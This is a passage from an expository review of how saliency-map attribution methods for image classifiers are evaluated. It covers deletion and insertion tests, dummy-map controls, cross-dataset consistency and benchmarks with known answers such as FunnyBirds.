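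They also compared the two removal orders image by image. Each score is an average drop in confidence, and a large drop is good when the most relevant pixels are removed first but bad when the least relevant are. The correlation between the scores ranged from 0.11 for the edge detector to 0.77 for SHAP, so maps that do well on one test tend to do badly on the other. A likely reason is that the model loses confidence easily on some images, whichever pixels the test removes. Subtracting one score from the other, as the symmetric relevance gain does, would remove some of this shared effect.

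Tomsett and colleagues present their results as an illustration because the results come from one small network. They recommend repeating the checks for each new model and dataset.

### Maps that ignore the model

In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023) applied 14 quality measures to nine attribution methods and three dummy maps that can't be explanations: random values, an edge filter, and a blob in the centre of the image. They used 2,000 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16, and 2,000 CIFAR-10 images with another ResNet-50.

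Six of the measures, including pixel-by-pixel deletion and patch deletion, were meant to test faithfulness, but none of them ranked all three dummies low in every setting. Both deletion tests gave the random map a good rank with the ResNet-50. Another measure, which checks whether adding features steadily raises confidence, ranked the central blob first on one dataset and last on the other.

The random map is the fairest of these controls. A central blob may find the right pixels more often than chance without explaining the model, because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle. Wang and Wang's finding that scattered holes are especially disruptive makes the random map's success on single pixels less surprising. But the random map also ranked well on patches of 14 by 14 pixels, so using patches doesn't reliably fix the problem.

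Stassin and colleagues also used Kendall's tau to measure how much a test's ranking of methods changes with the replacement value. With no ties, tau is the share of pairs of methods that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. For pixel deletion, tau was sometimes below 0.2, so the two rankings agreed on fewer than 60% of pairs. For patch deletion, it stayed above 0.85, so they agreed on more than about 92% of pairs. Patch deletion was more consistent, but that did not make it valid, because it still gave a random map a good rank.

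No two faithfulness measures were significantly correlated in all three settings, but two measures of a map's simplicity agreed almost perfectly, with a tau of at least 0.94. Stassin and colleagues recommend using faithfulness measures to compare methods whose maps look similar, because speckled gradient maps usually score better than other kinds. They did not include the insertion AUC, so their results are only indirect evidence about it.

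Dummy maps can also score well on Ra-NEM's extra checks. The fixed blob got the best possible score on two measures of stability under noise because it never changes. The random map, which is different every time, did well when the network's weights were randomised.

### From one dataset to another

In *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024) asked whether results from one dataset carry over to others. They used eight image datasets and 14 measures, 11 of which mask part of the input. The measures included insertion and deletion in both orders. To limit the effect of unnatural images, they removed at most 15% of the pixels in the deletion test.

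They found that results, including those of the randomisation check, varied considerably between datasets. DeepSHAP, which has a strong theoretical basis, did not beat DeepLIFT, a related method that needs less computation, on every dataset. They also confirmed, with more methods and datasets, Tomsett and colleagues' finding that different measures seem to capture different properties.

Gevaert and colleagues therefore recommend testing attribution methods on the intended data and model. This is sensible, and it means a good score on ImageNet is weak support for using the same method on medical scans. But a new test on the scans would show only which method scores best there, and all the doubts about what the score measures would still apply.

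### Tests with a known answer

The most direct way to check a test is to apply it where the correct explanation is at least partly known. Gevaert and colleagues describe how Yang and Kim (2019) pasted objects into photographs of scenes and trained a network to classify either the object or the scene. A good map should give the object more weight when the network is trained to classify objects. This setup establishes which region should matter more, but not how much each pixel should score.

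Hesse and colleagues (2023) made more precise comparisons possible with FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-generated birds. A researcher can remove a part, such as the beak or the wings, and render the bird without it, leaving no black patch or guessed background. The fall in the network's output is an estimate of how much the network relies on that part, and a good map should reflect the size of that fall.

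In 2024, Hesse and colleagues applied a similar idea to photographs with the in-domain single-deletion score. They trained the model to handle images with one missing patch, then deleted each patch by itself and compared the resulting drops with the map's scores. The test never uses a mostly empty image. But as with F-Fidelity, the result applies to the model after the extra training, which may differ from the original.

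Insertion and deletion need not agree with such a test, even when the model handles every altered image perfectly. All three tests favour the same order in the four-patch model. In Shanklin and colleagues' example with interacting features, however, the map that ranks features by their single drops has the best deletion AUC of the three maps compared but the worst insertion AUC. The tests can also disagree when evidence is redundant, because a single-deletion test rates both copies as unimportant, while a deletion test that removes both shows that they matter.

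Tomsett and colleagues' one-pixel measure gives a rough idea of the agreement in practice, though they did not train their network to handle missing pixels. Its correlation with most-relevant-first deletion ranged from 0.00 for SHAP to 0.34 for plain gradients. Some of the disagreement may be noise, because removing one pixel has so small an effect, and removing patches instead might give better agreement.

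The artificial birds have a few distinct parts, while the evidence in a photograph may be spread over texture, background and overlapping objects. A test that ranks maps correctly on the birds could still fail on photographs, where it has to cover part of the image instead of rendering the scene again without that part. Tomsett and colleagues ran into this problem in early experiments, where they generated images by fixed rules so that they would know the correct maps. This worked only with very simple models, and the results did not match what they later found with more complex models and datasets.
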